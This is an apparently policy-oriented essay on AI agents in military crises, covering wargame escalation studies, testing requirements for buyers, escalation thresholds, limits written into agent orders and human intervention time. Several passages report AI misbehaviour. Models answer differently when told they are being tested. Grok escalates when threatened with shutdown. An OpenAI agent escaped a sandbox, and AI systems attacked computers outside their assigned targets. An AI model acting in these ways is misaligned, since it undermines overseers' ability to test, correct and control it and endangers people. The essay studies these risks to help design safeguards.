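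Repetition doesn't explain the whole gap either. Payne counted 268 nuclear-level moves among the roughly 616 choices his players made that were followed by another turn. That is about 44%, well above the 23% for the most forceful model in the benchmark. The gap may be even wider for actual nuclear strikes. At a rate of 2% per choice, only about 48% of games with 32 choices would include one. The comparison is rough, partly because many of the 268 moves were only signals, but Payne's games seem to have drawn out more nuclear behaviour than the written questions did.

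### The same models with different goals

One possible reason is that the games rewarded escalation. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes three versions of a wargame in which AI players ran two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute. League and Dawson are analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. Earlier studies had led them to expect escalation.

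In the first version, the players set their own aims and described their moves in their own words. The two countries carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. When the analysts then gave one side, Red, new tactical nuclear weapons, the players again found ways out of the crisis, this time without demonstrations. Finally, the analysts told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

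League and Dawson suggest that escalation may come from the goals a game sets rather than from the model's own tendencies. They ran each version only a few times and say their results can't settle the question. Their games also differed from Payne's in at least two ways. The players started without set goals, and they did not choose from a menu. Either difference might explain why League and Dawson saw less escalation at first, but the final version suggests that models can escalate without a menu.

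*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a game at George Mason University's National Security Institute in which the instructions encouraged the opposite behaviour. ChatGPT played Russia against 15 NATO defence attachés and senior officers in an Arctic crisis. Over five turns, representing about 24 hours, it blocked a Norwegian boarding party with armed coast guard ships, invented a legal justification and banned crude oil exports from the Arctic. It stayed below open war and never made a nuclear threat.

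The organisers had included a penalty for escalation in the model's instructions. Experts on Russia thought the model was too measured to be convincing, though participants noticed that it sometimes kept up the pressure regardless of what NATO did. The organisers thought its caution also came partly from the way such models are trained, which tends to produce reasoned, middle-of-the-road answers. This was one game with an old model, so it doesn't show that a penalty would reliably restrain an agent.

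If goals cause the escalation, that is only partly reassuring, because a military agent always has a goal, and "settle the dispute on our terms" is close to how a government might brief its commanders. However, a commander can change the wording of an order far more easily than the training of a model. An order to "keep the strait open" might lead to different recommendations from "keep the strait open without taking any step that the other side could mistake for preparing an attack". Nobody has tested how much such wording helps when an agent works for days and sets its own sub-goals.

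### What such games can show

The nuclear policy analyst Ankit Panda and the wargaming expert Andrew Reddie think many people have misread these experiments. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), they argue that wargames exist to study how people think under pressure. Players bring professional habits and fears to the game, and they explain their reasoning afterwards. Researchers can learn about language models from games between them, but little about how a war between human-led governments would unfold.

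This is a strong objection to using models as cheap substitutes for human players, but it matters less to an officer deciding whether to field an agent, who wants to know how the model itself behaves. League and Dawson likewise reply that AI will increasingly help people make decisions in crises, so its behaviour is a proper subject for wargames.

Panda and Reddie also explain why models might escalate. Models learn from published writing on nuclear strategy, which covers threats and resolve much more than accepting defeat or ending a war early. Governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on others believing them. Officials' private doubts rarely appear in the training text.

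This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't easily account for the first two versions of League and Dawson's game, in which the players had presumably learned from much the same writing and still found ways out. Both explanations could be partly right. The writing may teach a model what determined leaders do, and a goal such as winning a dispute may lead the model to act like one. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving the same goals to models trained on different texts, but few researchers outside the AI companies can train such models.

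Using a language model to run a wargame as well as play in it creates another risk. The umpire of a wargame decides what happens after an ambiguous move, such as a drone flying close to a warship. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, warns that if a language model is the umpire, its words determine both what a player attempts and what happens in the game. A model umpire that tends to treat close approaches as attacks could start a war that neither player chose. Matlin argues that no wargame run with language models should inform military plans or crisis decisions without a safety case that outsiders can audit, and that the games are useful for now as stress tests.

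### Comparisons with people

An officer also needs to know whether a human staff would do any better, but there is little evidence on this. Payne's games had no human players, and Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers.

Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, made one of the few recent comparisons between models and people. They gave six models the same background reading and lists of options that groups of graduate students had received in four training exercises run by American universities. The exercises covered the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire in the United States. The models picked the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% of the time in the second.

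The wildfire exercise had only one round, and models and students agreed most in that exercise, so its absence would have lowered the second-round figures even if nothing else had changed. The fall therefore isn't clear evidence that models drift away from human judgment as a crisis goes on. The researchers also don't report how often two groups of students would have agreed with each other, so 33% might be a normal level of disagreement.

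Both students and models chose more severe actions in the second round. Gemini and Claude shifted the most, while ChatGPT 5.2 stayed fairly steady. The same model had avoided nuclear weapons in most of Payne's open-ended games but used or threatened them in every deadline game. The models usually explained their choices in terms of cooperation and stability, even as the choices became harsher, so their explanations gave a misleading impression of the trend.

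The students were not experienced commanders. The experts in Lamparth and colleagues' study were more like commanders, but the models in that study are now obsolete. It is therefore unclear whether a current model is more likely to escalate than the officers it would advise.

### Newer models

Tests of more recent models are simpler than Payne's games. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each scenario had a high or low chance of success, public support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. Each model rated each of the 32 combinations ten times.

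Half the runs included an extra sentence telling the model it was being tested for alignment with human values. With that sentence, average willingness to start a war fell from about 21 to 7. Every model's average dropped, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from about 27 to nearly zero.

The sentence also changed what the models' answers depended on. The chance of success mattered most for 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian deaths mattered most for 12 when it was included. This was mainly because the models gave less weight to success and public support. The weight they gave to civilian deaths showed no clear overall increase. Chupilkin doesn't conclude that the models were being deceptive, and a sentence this direct would be unusual in real use. But an officer who tested a model with prompts that openly mentioned safety could badly underestimate how likely it would be to recommend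 force once in service.

In November 2026, Fitoussi ran informal experiments with some of the newest models: versions of Claude, GPT, Grok, Mistral and Kimi. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026) describes them on a personal website. The experiments are useful for suggesting what to test but are weak evidence about how the models would behave in military use.

In one scenario, an AI managed a crisis for a government after a minor naval incident with no injuries. All five models chose a diplomatic protest every time. Fitoussi then added a condition to the scenario: if the AI chose de-escalation again, parliament would shut it down that night and replace it with equally competent diplomats. Grok switched to escalation in 299 of 300 runs, even though this raised the risk of war. The other four models almost never did. Military agents will sometimes learn from messages or logs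 that someone plans to replace them, so how this knowledge affects their choices deserves a proper study.

In another scenario, models had to decide whether to destroy a missile battery that was about to kill 1,000 civilians, when the strike would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose to strike in 27 of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were Chinese and in none of 32 when they were American. It never mentioned nationality in its explanations. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern, so a result for one model may not hold for another, even one from the same company and generation.

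### What a buyer should require

A force that buys an agent can ask the supplier for tests like these, but a general score for "escalation" would be of little use. Scale AI recommends several practices in *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026). They include repeating each question, shuffling the order of the options, varying the country and the context, and checking whether the list leaves out answers the model would have given. A buyer should require all of these, and several more that follow from the problems above:

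- **The whole agent.** The supplier should test the model with the instructions, memory and tools that the force will use. Jensen and colleagues note that a configured system may behave differently from the base model.
- **Choices from the actual mission.** An agent that watches a strait will never choose between conventional and nuclear war. It will decide whether to send a drone closer to a coast or recommend moving warships, so the test should offer those choices. It should also let the agent wait, ask for more information or hand the decision to an officer.
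- **One change at a time.** The same crisis should run with and without a deadline, with a broad goal and a restrained one, and with the countries' names swapped. If the recommendation changes, the buyer will know why.
- **Rates for each decision and for a whole operation.** Suppose an agent makes a needlessly provocative recommendation 1% of the time and decides once an hour. If its decisions were independent, the chance of at least one such recommendation in 72 hours would be about 52%.
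- **Runs that don't look like tests.** Some runs should mention safety testing and others should resemble ordinary work.
- **Human teams.** Several groups of experienced officers should work through the same scenarios. One group isn't enough, because the buyer also needs to know how much competent officers disagree.
- **Separate records of choices and accidents.** If a software fault or a garbled message makes a move more severe, the log should show what the agent originally chose.

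The buyer should also decide before the test which results would rule the agent out. Otherwise, managers of a programme that is behind schedule will find it easy to dismiss a bad result as a quirk of the scenario. Occasional harsh advice may be tolerable from an agent that only summarises shipping reports, if an officer reads it with plenty of time to spare. The limit should be much stricter for an agent that can move a drone without human approval.

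These tests would not be very expensive. League and Dawson estimate that a few hundred runs with a single model could show whether the goal or the menu of options causes escalation in wargames. Bringing in enough experienced officers for a fair comparison would cost more. Scale AI warns that doing all the testing it recommends would not by itself make a model ready to inform national-security decisions.

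## Setting escalation thresholds for an agent

Tests can show how readily a model recommends force, but the officer who fields the agent still has to tell it where to stop. In a crisis, those limits are escalation thresholds, the points at which at least one side treats the conflict as a different kind of conflict. These thresholds are hard to write into an order because they depend partly on what the other side thinks.

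### What a threshold is

An escalation threshold depends on more than the amount of damage. *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 RAND Corporation study, illustrates this with the American campaigns against Japan. The first firebombing of Tokyo caused more death and damage than any later air raid, yet both governments saw the atomic bombing of Hiroshima as the start of a new phase. American submarines went from sinking few merchant ships to wrecking the Japanese economy without any single attack changing the terms of the war.

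The best-known model of escalation thresholds is the ladder in *On Escalation* (1965), by the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. It starts with an "ostensible crisis", in which neither side takes the other's demands seriously, and ends in "spasm war", in which a country fires everything it has. The Harvard Crimson (1965) counted forty-four rungs and six thresholds. More than half the rungs involve nuclear weapons, so the ladder has the least detail at the bottom, where an agent that moves cameras and adjusts jammers would do nearly all its work.

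Kahn meant the ladder as a list of options rather than a forecast. In passages collected by the Hudson Institute, he valued the line between using and not using nuclear weapons because both sides could easily recognise it. He also warned that countries can rarely restore a custom after breaking it, and thought escalation more likely to get out of control at the second or third nuclear use than at the first. The same caution makes sense lower on the ladder. If a drone flies close to a foreign coast and nothing happens, a staff may conclude that such flights are safe, when in fact the other government hasn't yet decided how to respond.

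In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling argued that limits enemies can find without talking to each other need a conspicuous break, such as a coastline. An attack on an American ship at sea would be serious, but an attack on California would differ in kind, even if the ship and the state held the same missiles. He wrote that honour and outrage "are not meant to be matters of degree". A coast is a useful limit for an agent because both governments can see it on a map. A rule that the agent may point up to 40% of its sensors north is useless as a signal, since only one side knows about it.

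*Dangerous Thresholds*, a RAND study, argues that the image of an escalation ladder can mislead. Nobody can say whether gravely insulting a country's religion is a higher rung than trying to kill its leader. The ladder also doesn't account for conflicts that escalate by mistake, as they often do, because people can't fall up a ladder. The study instead compares escalation to crossing a steep mountainside, where a slip takes you towards the worst outcome at the bottom. Hersman (2020) adds that disinformation and the blurring of conventional and nuclear forces have made the routes from crisis to war less predictable than the older theories suggest.

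### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

Deliberate escalation happens when a government knowingly crosses a threshold, either to gain an advantage or to warn of worse to come. Its opponent can try to deter such escalation with threats.

Inadvertent escalation happens when a government deliberately does something without realising that the other side will see it as crossing a line. The political scientist Barry Posen gave the classic warning about this in the 1980s. NATO planned to attack Soviet air-defence radars in a conventional war, and would probably also have hunted Soviet missile submarines, for ordinary military reasons. Moscow would have lost part of its warning system and part of its ability to retaliate, and might have used its nuclear weapons for fear of losing them. Threats can't prevent this kind of escalation, because nobody has decided to escalate.

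Accidental escalation starts with an act that nobody intended. In August 1940 German bombers hit London by mistake and Britain bombed Berlin the next night, which contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz. *Dangerous Thresholds* also classes escalation as accidental when forces deliberately do something their leaders never intended.

An agent makes it harder to tell inadvertent escalation from accidental escalation. If a commander approves a drone flight without knowing how alarming it will look, any escalation is inadvertent. If the agent sends the drone because it misinterpreted the commander's order, the escalation is accidental. The government on the northern shore sees the same drone in both cases, but the remedies differ. The commander needs to know more about the opponent in the first case, and needs a more reliable agent or tighter limits in the second.

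The RAND study describes how NATO planners in 1995 chose cruise missiles to hit an air-defence target in western Bosnia because the missiles suited the job. Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw the first use of cruise missiles as a major escalation. An agent that ranks its options by speed, range and fuel would make the same choice for the same reasons.

Escalation is vertical when the fighting becomes more intense, for example through new weapons or new kinds of target, and horizontal when it spreads to new places. Cyber operations can escalate a conflict in both ways. If an agent breaks into a foreign navy's files and the server holding them is in a neutral country, it has widened the conflict, perhaps without any officer noticing.

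An inadvertent step can lead to a war that somebody chooses. In 1950 UN forces advanced into North Korea without expecting China to intervene, and Chinese leaders then decided to fight. MIT Center for International Studies' *Wars Are Not Accidents* argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that few wars have begun without policymakers' approval. This is a good reason to doubt scenarios in which one stray drone starts a world war. But the historical evidence comes from crises in which people took nearly all the steps between a mistake and war, and could have stopped.

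### Why thresholds are hard to put in an order

The Korean case also shows that outsiders can misplace a threshold. Historians long assumed that China intervened because UN forces approached its border at the Yalu River. Research in Chinese records later suggested that Beijing's threshold was the 38th parallel, far to the south. If so, an order to stay away from the Yalu would have set the limit too far north.

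Often there is no threshold to discover, because governments may not know how they would react to, say, an attack on a satellite until it happens. Thresholds also change. Unrestricted submarine warfare caused shock in the First World War, but by the Second hardly anyone expected submarines to follow the old rules. During the Cuban missile crisis, new thresholds kept emerging. An agent with a three-day order may therefore be following limits that were sensible when the order was given but have since become dangerous.

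A series of small steps is even harder to handle. Schelling traces "salami tactics" to a child whose parent has told him not to go in the water. He sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades, and each move differs so little from the last that the parent never finds a good moment to object. An agent can do the same without planning to cheat, because it looks for the most useful step its limits allow and then starts the next one from there.

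### Six permitted steps in the strait

Suppose the agent on its 72-hour watch takes the six steps below. A person or a standing rule has authorised each one.

| Hour | Step | Authority for it | What the northern government might think |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | A drone flies 15 nautical miles from the northern coast | The agent may move drones outside territorial waters, which end at 12 | They are looking for gaps in our defences |
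| 26 | A destroyer's radar begins to track two missile batteries on the shore | The agent may direct ships' sensors | They are preparing to hit the batteries |
| 31 | Software enters the harbour authority's network and reads its sailing schedule | An officer approved collecting shipping data | They are getting ready to sabotage the port |
| 36 | Jamming against small drones moves to a new frequency and disturbs a coastal radar | An officer started the jamming and approved the band | They are blinding us |
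| 41 | Minehunters sail towards the strait | The commander accepted the agent's recommendation | They are clearing a path for warships |
| 44 | A ship leaves for the nearest allied port with fuel and ammunition | The agent may order routine resupply | They expect a long fight |

Each step has an innocent purpose, and officers on different watches approved some of them, but nobody approved the steps as a whole. From the northern shore, the steps together look much like the start of an attack.

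Suppose the northern government initially believes there is a 5% chance that an attack is coming, or odds of 1 to 19, and considers each step twice as likely if its rival is preparing an attack as it would be otherwise. Each step then doubles the odds. After one step, the estimate is about 10%, which is hardly alarming. After six, the odds are 64 to 19, or about 77%.

This calculation wrongly treats the steps as separate pieces of evidence. Several of them may stem from one mistaken entry about minelaying in the agent's memory. An analyst who knew that would discount them heavily, but the northern government can't see that memory. The government may also miss some steps, or discover the network intrusion late and mistake it for a response to a later event.

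### Writing the limits into an order

An order for this watch might read as follows:

- The agent may not fire, select a target for firing, start jamming, or change anything on a foreign network. It may not enter any network used for air defence, early warning or nuclear forces.
- The agent must ask the watch officer before it first uses any type of sensor or tool, before it repeats a step to which the other side has reacted, and before it acts on a conclusion that rests only on its own notes.
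- No more than two kinds of pressure may be in place at once. The kinds are close flights, radar tracking of weapons, network entry, jamming, warship movements and forward supply. No more than two drones may fly off the northern coast at a time.
- Aircraft must stay 20 nautical miles from the northern coast and out of third countries' airspace. The agent may not use or enter servers in countries outside an approved list.
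- After ten minutes without contact, the agent may take no new steps. After an hour, it must bring its drones home by a fixed route. All its permissions end at hour 72.

The numbers are only examples. The list of forbidden acts is specific because a ban on "provocative" behaviour would leave the model to decide what provokes a foreign government. Warning and nuclear systems get special protection because of Posen's argument that damage to them could make a government fear losing its ability to retaliate.

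The triggers for asking a human are meant to catch changes that the order's author couldn't foresee. The rule about the agent's own notes addresses a different danger. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) argues that escalation risk grows when actions rest on data that a system has validated itself. In the strait, the agent would have to show the officer evidence of minelaying other than its own earlier suspicion.

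The cap would have stopped the agent at hour 31, because entering the harbour network would have added a third kind of pressure. An officer would then have had to look at the first three rows of the table together. The northern government's estimate in the calculation above is about 17% after two steps. The cap counts what the other side may notice, unlike an irreversibility budget, which counts what the force can't undo.

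A daily cap would be weaker, because the agent could resume after midnight while the other government still remembered the day before. A cap on a single agent would also fail if the air force ran a second agent with its own allowance of two, so a headquarters has to keep one count for the whole area. The categories are still a guess about what alarms the other side. Regional specialists and diplomats should help choose them, and the officers taking over each watch should check that they still make sense.

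The 20-mile boundary allows for navigation errors and for disagreement about where the line is. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz, and the two governments disputed whether it had entered Iranian airspace. President Trump approved a retaliatory strike and then called it off, saying the expected deaths were disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The episode suggests that losing a drone may fall below an escalation threshold that losing a pilot would cross. This difference is useful in a crisis, but it may also tempt both sides to take more risks with drones.

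Ordinary software can enforce the distances, the timers and the list of tools, but the watch officer should judge whether the other side has reacted to a step.

### When the agent loses contact

Halting when communications fail can be risky. A drone in the air can only circle, land or fly home, and the other side could switch the agent off by jamming its link. The commander would then lose surveillance of the strait just when jamming might be the first sign of an attack. If every drone and ship suddenly withdrew, the northern government might even think its rival was clearing the area before a strike.

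If the agent continues while out of contact, it works from old orders. The two governments may have agreed to pull back in the meantime, and a drone that kept flying towards the coast would make the commander's side look dishonest. Nobody could correct a mistake in the agent's memory either.

The draft order is meant to combine some of the benefits of each. For the first hour, the agent can keep watching from where it is, preferably with sensors that emit no signal, but it can't move closer or try anything new. The ship's defences against incoming missiles stay under the crew's control and don't depend on the agent. These limits reduce the information the agent can collect, and a capable opponent could exploit the one-hour limit, but in a tense peace a mistaken escalation is probably worse than a gap in surveillance. For an agent coordinating a medical evacuation, carrying on might be the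 better default.

The timer should run in ordinary software outside the model and restart only when an authenticated message arrives from the watch officer. Otherwise the model might treat a broken link as a brief delay, or an agent that can send but not receive might appear to be in contact.

### Agents that attack networks

These choices are harder for agents built to operate inside an opponent's computers. The US Army has a programme for such agents, called ECHOTRIBBLE. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a document for potential contractors describes the programme as "primarily focused" on offensive missions. The agents would find their way through networks and "neutralize" targets, which could mean temporarily disabling, completely disabling or deleting them.

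Public records confirm parts of this. Stanciuc (2026), in *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE*, reports that Army Cyber Command's technology centre and a partner organisation chose an unnamed company's bid on 8 October, from 65 initial papers. A public event page called for a tool that "must operate with minimal human oversight", including in air-gapped systems, which aren't connected to outside networks. Slides from June gave a planned prototype date of about 23 November, roughly six months after work was due to start. There was still no contract in October, so that date had probably slipped.

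The Army's public position is more cautious. In August Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, said "humans are all responsible for risk" when discussing agents that hunt for intruders in the Pentagon's own network. According to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*, he said the command had not let any agent accept risk by itself. He was describing current practice, so his statement doesn't conflict with plans for a more independent offensive tool, but it suggests the command would have to change that practice to use one as advertised.

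The reference to air-gapped systems matters most for escalation, because an agent inside such a network may be unable to reach its commander. Lost communications would then be its normal condition, and nobody could tell it about a ceasefire. The approving officer would have to decide beforehand which systems it may access, whether it may disable them or only observe, and when it must stop. The word "neutralize" is too broad because it could cover both temporary disruption, which leaves room to back down, and deletion, which may not. Directive 3000.09 excludes cyber capabilities, so nobody would have to answer these questions in its senior reviews.

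David Krueger, a machine-learning professor who founded a group that wants a moratorium on AI development, told Biddle that a mandate to neutralise threats would be "incredibly dangerous" given how current AI fails. He pointed to AI systems that had knowingly attacked computers outside their assigned targets. The public documents don't show what safeguards ECHOTRIBBLE would have.

Whether such an agent would cause escalation depends partly on whether governments base their escalation thresholds on an attack's effects or on the means used. A government that looks at effects would treat a cyberattack that shuts down a port as seriously as a bomb that does the same damage, while one that looks at means may respond more mildly to the cyberattack. In survey experiments, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider (2019), cited in a 2020 Hoover Institution slide presentation, found that Americans were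 less willing to support military retaliation for a cyberattack than for a conventional attack with comparable effects. Studies of real cyber campaigns have also found that few led to wider conflict.

This is fairly good evidence about the past, but an officer shouldn't rely on it in a crisis between nuclear powers. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* points out that nobody has seen cyber operations in a military crisis between two nuclear-armed peers. Survey respondents also knew what the attack had done, but a government that has just found an intruder in its network may not know.

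*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes a wargame with 580 players. Fear of cyber weaknesses in their own nuclear systems did not push players directly into using nuclear weapons first, though such weaknesses encouraged some to delegate launch authority in advance or automate it. Access to the other side's nuclear systems was the greater worry, because players' overconfidence in it encouraged more aggressive attacks on the other side's nuclear forces. An agent that appears to offer easy access to an enemy's network could make a commander similarly overconfident.

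### Telling a malfunction from an order

A government that finds foreign software in its network has to guess why it is there. *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (Acton, 2020) describes three ways it could wrongly conclude that its nuclear forces are under attack. It could mistake spying for sabotage, malware could spread by accident from an ordinary military system to a nuclear one, or the government could blame the wrong country for a third country's intrusion. An agent that chooses its own route makes accidental spread more plausible, because even its owners may not know where it will go next.

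An opponent could look for signs of a malfunction, such as an action that stops soon after a complaint, makes no military sense or comes while the rest of the force is at its usual level of readiness. But a government that had ordered a probe would also stop when caught and blame the software. That excuse is easier to believe, and therefore more tempting to use, now that agents are widely known to malfunction.

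A government's admission that its agent malfunctioned is more convincing if the government gives something up or takes a risk in making it. It could report the fault before the other side finds it, pull back other forces or share part of the agent's log. The log might reveal secret tools and sources, so officials would hesitate to share it when speed matters most. They could make sharing easier by keeping a separate record of times, locations and commands that they would be willing to show a rival.

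### Threats that nobody can call off

Automation can send unwanted signals, but a government might also use it to send one on purpose. In a game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel has the advantage, because only the other driver can now prevent the crash. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Delegating Destruction* that an automatic nuclear launch system could work the same way. A president who threatens nuclear war may lose their nerve, while a computer would not be deterred by the fact that launching is suicidal.

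Their survey experiments describe a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Russia threatens to launch a nuclear weapon if NATO uses missiles or aircraft against its forces. Some participants read that Vladimir Putin would decide whether to launch, and others that a computer would launch automatically. In the first study, of 800 members of the British public, those who read about the automatic system put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than those who read about Putin. They were also more likely to strongly oppose defying the threat (20% compared with 11%).

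The effect was limited, since between 42% and 47% of people in that study still supported defying the threat. Later versions with milder wording surveyed about 1,060 members of the public and 117 British MPs, and Schwartz and Horowitz describe the evidence across all three as somewhat inconsistent. The scenario told people that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was switched on. A real government would find that hard to verify, because an adversary can announce an automatic system and secretly keep an override.

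Schwartz and Horowitz don't recommend building such a system, and the arguments against it are strong. Giving up the ability to back down helps only if the adversary learns of it in time and hasn't done the same. Warning systems also fail, and an automatic launcher would have no officer to catch the error, as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983 when a Soviet computer reported an American missile attack. Petrov, the duty officer, judged it a false alarm and didn't report it up the chain.

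Backing down also requires someone who can give the order. In a passage quoted in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), Schelling notes that in 1945 the United States wanted a Japanese government that could still order soldiers on the Pacific islands to surrender. A government that can't recall its agents has little to offer its enemy in return for restraint. Kahn likewise observed that an agreement usually requires both sides, even though one side can start a quarrel.

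An agent built on a language model would be a poor tool for making automatic threats. To be credible, such a threat needs a known trigger and a known response, but Jensen and colleagues found that models often changed their answer to the same crisis question. An opponent might fear the agent without knowing how to avoid setting it off. Commanders who want to send a warning should choose the action themselves and keep the agent's routine movements from making the warning unclear.

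### Arrangements between rivals

Rivals have long had ways to control incidents. Washington and Moscow, for example, set up a direct link, the Hot Line, in 1963. In 1965 Kahn wrote that when he asked audiences how President Johnson would respond to a Soviet strike that destroyed New York, the overwhelming majority suggested getting on the Hot Line. He thought that five years earlier most would have expected a large nuclear response without further communication. He attributed the change to serious and fictional discussions, which had taught people that such a crisis might be controlled.

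Other agreements deal with specific dangers. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other about accidental or unexplained incidents that might involve a nuclear detonation. A 1972 agreement set rules for their warships and aircraft when they met at sea, and a 1989 agreement covered several dangerous activities, including interference with military command networks. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use a direct line and their nuclear notification centres for serious cyber incidents. The voluntary Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which navies including those of the United States and China adopted in 2014, gives ships standard signals and advice on safe distances.

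None of these was written for agents. Crews can agree by radio to change course, but a drone may have nobody listening, and its commander may be a thousand miles away. Rules for encounters between uncrewed systems could set minimum distances and require each side to name a contact who can order its drones to turn back. In civil aviation, a pilot whose radio fails sets a standard transponder code and follows a set procedure, so controllers know what to expect. Two navies could agree on a similar signal for a drone that has lost its link and is returning home. They would have to accept that the signal reveals the drone's position and confirms that jamming works.

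A duty to report malfunctions could build on the 1971 promise. The system's owner would report where the system is, what it might do next, how the owner is trying to stop it and when its permissions run out. This would be a lot to ask for a secret cyber agent, since the owner would be admitting to an intrusion. Governments might find it easier to start with drones at sea, which the other side can usually see already.

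Very little of this exists yet. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* finds no agreed definitions, rules or accountability mechanisms for military AI among the nuclear powers, only a growing consensus that humans should authorise nuclear launches. Jensen and colleagues count seven nuclear-armed states, including Russia, that have said in some form that humans will stay in control of nuclear use. Schwartz and Horowitz wrote a few months earlier that Russia had made no such pledge, so whether even this consensus includes Russia depends on how generously one reads its statements.

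A channel also needs someone to answer it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. If the northern government calls about an agent's drone, the officer who answers must also be able to find out within minutes why it is there, and then turn it round.

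## Keeping enough time for a human decision

Whether an officer can turn a drone round in time depends on how fast the drone flies and how long each step of the intervention takes. The intervention window is the time from when a human could first notice a problem until nobody can prevent its effect. Within that window, people and machines have to detect the problem, understand it, decide what to do, transmit the order and halt the action.

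Suppose the agent in the strait sends a drone towards foreign patrol boats in open water, where no software boundary stops it. The drone is 20 miles away and covers two miles a minute, which leaves ten minutes for a human decision. The times below are invented.

| Stage | What happens | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The watch officer notices the new course | 3 |
| Understanding | The officer works out where the drone is going and why | 5 |
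| Decision | The officer calls a superior and they agree to stop it | 2 |
| Transmission | The order reaches the drone through a relay | 1 |
| Halt | The drone turns away | 1 |

The total is twelve minutes, so the drone reaches the boats two minutes before it turns. A faster radio would save a minute at most, which isn't enough. If the screen showed the agent's reason beside the new course, the officer might need two minutes instead of five to understand the change, and would then stop the drone with a minute to spare. The force could also allow more time by flying the drone at half the speed, so that it would take 20 minutes to arrive.

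OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system in the company's own data centres that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. That figure covers only the transmission and halt stages, and the whole process can take far longer. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that one of the company's agents reached the internet from a training sandbox and ran for two and a half hours.

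The earlier stages are slower. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI designed its monitors to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and must pause the training run if they can't. If those limits still apply, an hour may pass before the 35 seconds begin. A navy also has a harder job than OpenAI, which controls the computers it wants to stop. Halting a model's output doesn't recall a drone already in the air.

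### The pace of the Iran campaign

The American campaign against Iran in 2026 is the largest recent case of officers approving targets that software helped to find. Stanley told Congress that Maven and a companion data platform had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets. He said the systems had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds", but didn't explain which step took seconds. He also said the time needed to synchronise targeting across the region had fallen from weeks to hours.

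Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) reports a similar claim by Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign. He said AI tools had cut processes from hours or days to seconds, and that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot and when. Both statements can be true if software assembles a target file in seconds and an officer then studies it for longer. Neither man said how long the officers took to decide.

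The White House's *Peace Through Strength* (2026) confirms the target count and the 38 days of major combat, which average out to about 342 targets a day. The pace was higher early on. New Kerala's *US Reveals Epic Fury* reported more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) gives about 6,000 for the first 13 days, or about 460 a day, which leaves about 280 a day for the rest of the campaign.

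The number of people needed to review that many targets depends on how long each review takes. The Pentagon has published no review times, so the two used here, thirty minutes and twenty seconds, are assumptions. Thirty minutes might let a reviewer open the original images, check how old they are, look for civilians nearby and consult another source. +972 Magazine reported in 2024 that Israeli officers spent twenty seconds checking each target from Lavender, software that marked suspected militants in Gaza. Israel's army disputed that account. Responsible Statecraft, drawing on the same magazine, calls such approvals rubber-stamping.

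| Period | Targets a day | Reviewers needed at 30 minutes each | Total work at 20 seconds each | Time per target with 14 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | 1,000 | 42 | 5.6 hours | 10 minutes |
| First 13 days | 460 | 19 | 2.6 hours | 22 minutes |
| Whole campaign | 342 | 14 | 1.9 hours | 29 minutes |

The table assumes that each reviewer works one 12-hour shift a day. At the average pace, reviewing each target for 30 minutes would take 171 hours of work a day, enough for about 14 reviewers, with seven on duty at any time. One person spending 20 seconds on each could approve a whole day's targets in under two hours.

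Review time is therefore partly a staffing choice. In exercises with Maven, the 18th Airborne Corps used about 20 people to match a targeting cell that had used more than 2,000. Adding fourteen reviewers would enlarge the smaller cell considerably but would take less than 1% of the posts it saved. A command that allows 20 seconds per target has in effect decided not to assign those people to checking, even if nobody discussed it.

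The command would probably need more than 14 reviewers, because the estimate covers only targets that US forces struck, and reviewers also spend time on candidates they reject. If they rejected half, the command would need twice as many reviewers. It also couldn't draw them from just any office, since they need to know imagery, the region and the law.

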